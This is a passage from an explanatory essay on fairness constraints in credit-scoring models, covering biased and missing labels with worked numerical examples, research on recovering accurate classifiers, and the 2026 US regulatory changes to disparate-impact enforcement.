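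This argument is persuasive if the risk estimates are sound, but lenders base those estimates on records that their own past decisions helped to create.

### The case for parity

Past discrimination can make a group look riskier than it is. Someone whom banks have refused can't build a repayment record with them, and a low score may then lead to another refusal. If the people in A with a recorded 50% chance of repaying really had a 70% chance, an approval rate of 80% would raise A's average score by 15 points instead of lowering it by 3. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when a bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends too little to that group, and fairness constraints help in more situations.

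Credit also has benefits that repayment doesn't measure, since a loan may let someone buy a home or start a business. The model can include these benefits by counting each refusal as a loss of points for the applicant. In the example, parity at 80% does as well for A as no constraint if that loss is 22.5 points. But approving 40% of A does better than either as long as the loss is below 37.5 points. The benefits of credit are a good reason to lend more to A, but they don't show that A and B should have exactly the same approval rate.

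There is some evidence that American lenders still treat groups unequally. In the press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) reports that lenders in 2023 refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Rouzer puts the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans at 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. The press release comes from lawyers who are suing the government over fair lending, and the home ownership gap has many causes besides credit decisions.

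### Missing and biased labels

A lender sees whether someone repays only if it approves the loan. In the example, 62 of every 100 people in A would repay. If the bank has always lent only to the safest 20, its records show 18 repayments and two defaults. A new model that approves the same 20 people would have a recorded true positive rate of 18 out of 18, or 100%, but its actual rate is 18 out of 62, or 29%. An equal opportunity constraint based on these records would not account for the other 44 people who would have repaid. The same weakness affects Kozodoi and colleagues' results, because their datasets can record repayment only for people who received credit.

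Labels can also be wrong. Blum and Stangl proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) that, under certain conditions, an equal opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier from biased records, making decisions both fairer and more accurate.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, half of them strong and half weak. In both groups, 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones would repay. The most accurate rule approves the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones, and it is right 90% of the time. But the records wrongly list a random half of A's repayers as defaulters, so only 225 of the 500 strong applicants in A, fewer than half, appear to have repaid. A classifier trained on these records without a fairness constraint therefore rejects everyone in A.

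Because the errors are random, 90% of A's recorded repayers are still strong applicants, the same share as in B. Approving the strong applicants in both groups therefore satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records, and it is the most accurate rule that does so.

| Training | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 82.5% | 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 80% | 90% |

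A researcher with only the biased records would report that the fairness constraint lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, when it actually raised accuracy by 20 points. Demographic parity would lead to the same rule here because the groups really repay equally often.

The theorem requires the errors to be random and the best rule on correct data to satisfy the constraint. If only 300 people in A were strong, the best rule would approve 79% of A's repayers and 90% of B's, which would violate the constraint. The errors must also not be too common. If the records listed nine in ten of A's repayers as defaulters, the most accurate rule that met the constraint would refuse everyone in both groups.

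*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to more kinds of data and classifier. The best classifier must still be fair on the true data, and must also be robust in a technical sense. A lender can't check these conditions from the biased records alone, so the theorem gives reason to doubt reported accuracy losses but doesn't guarantee that a constraint will help.

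The *ABCFair* (2024) benchmark offers a more direct test. It covers 10 fairness methods and six tabular datasets, and includes data with two sets of labels, one less biased than the other. Researchers can train a model on the more biased labels and score it against the less biased ones, as in the last column of the table above. The paper calls for testing more methods and using data from other fields. In lending, a second set of labels would be hard to get because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

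### Less discriminatory models and US law

A lender can look for a less discriminatory model by training many versions with different features, settings or fairness constraints, then comparing how well they predict default and how much approval rates differ between groups. If one version has a smaller gap and predicts about as well as the current model, the lender can switch to it. Kozodoi and colleagues searched for the best trade-offs this way, though their search covered age groups and not race or sex. In the public policy problems, picking a fairer model from a large set greatly reduced precision.

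Until July 2026, Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gave American lenders a legal reason to search for less harmful alternatives. Under its "effects test", unequal results (disparate impact) could be illegal unless the lender showed a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed the disparate impact test. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the act does not authorise such claims. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), which adds that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal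 Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims.

Other laws still give some lenders a reason to search. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor therefore expects the CFPB's rule to have its largest effects on credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business loans (*CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). State laws also remain in force. In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). Group-specific cut-offs raise the same legal problem.

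The federal change may not last. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued in Massachusetts to overturn the rule, the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, as the CFPB acknowledges.

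The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes. These let a for-profit lender offer credit to a class of people who, under its usual standards, would probably be denied or get worse terms. Such a programme can widen access to credit without requiring equal approval rates across all of a bank's lending.

### Following real borrowers

Kozodoi and colleagues estimated profit from past loans, and Liu and colleagues simulated changes in credit scores. Neither team followed real borrowers after a lender introduced a constrained model. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) describes the long-term effects of fairness on lenders and individuals as unexplored. Someone may have studied them since, or a lender may have done so privately.

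A convincing study would randomly assign applicants to a constrained or an unconstrained model and follow everyone, including those refused, for at least the 18 to 24 months over which the 2003 data tracked defaults. The lender would also need to approve a small random sample of the people whom both models reject, because its usual records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The study would need about 3,800 borrowers under each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 10% to 12%.
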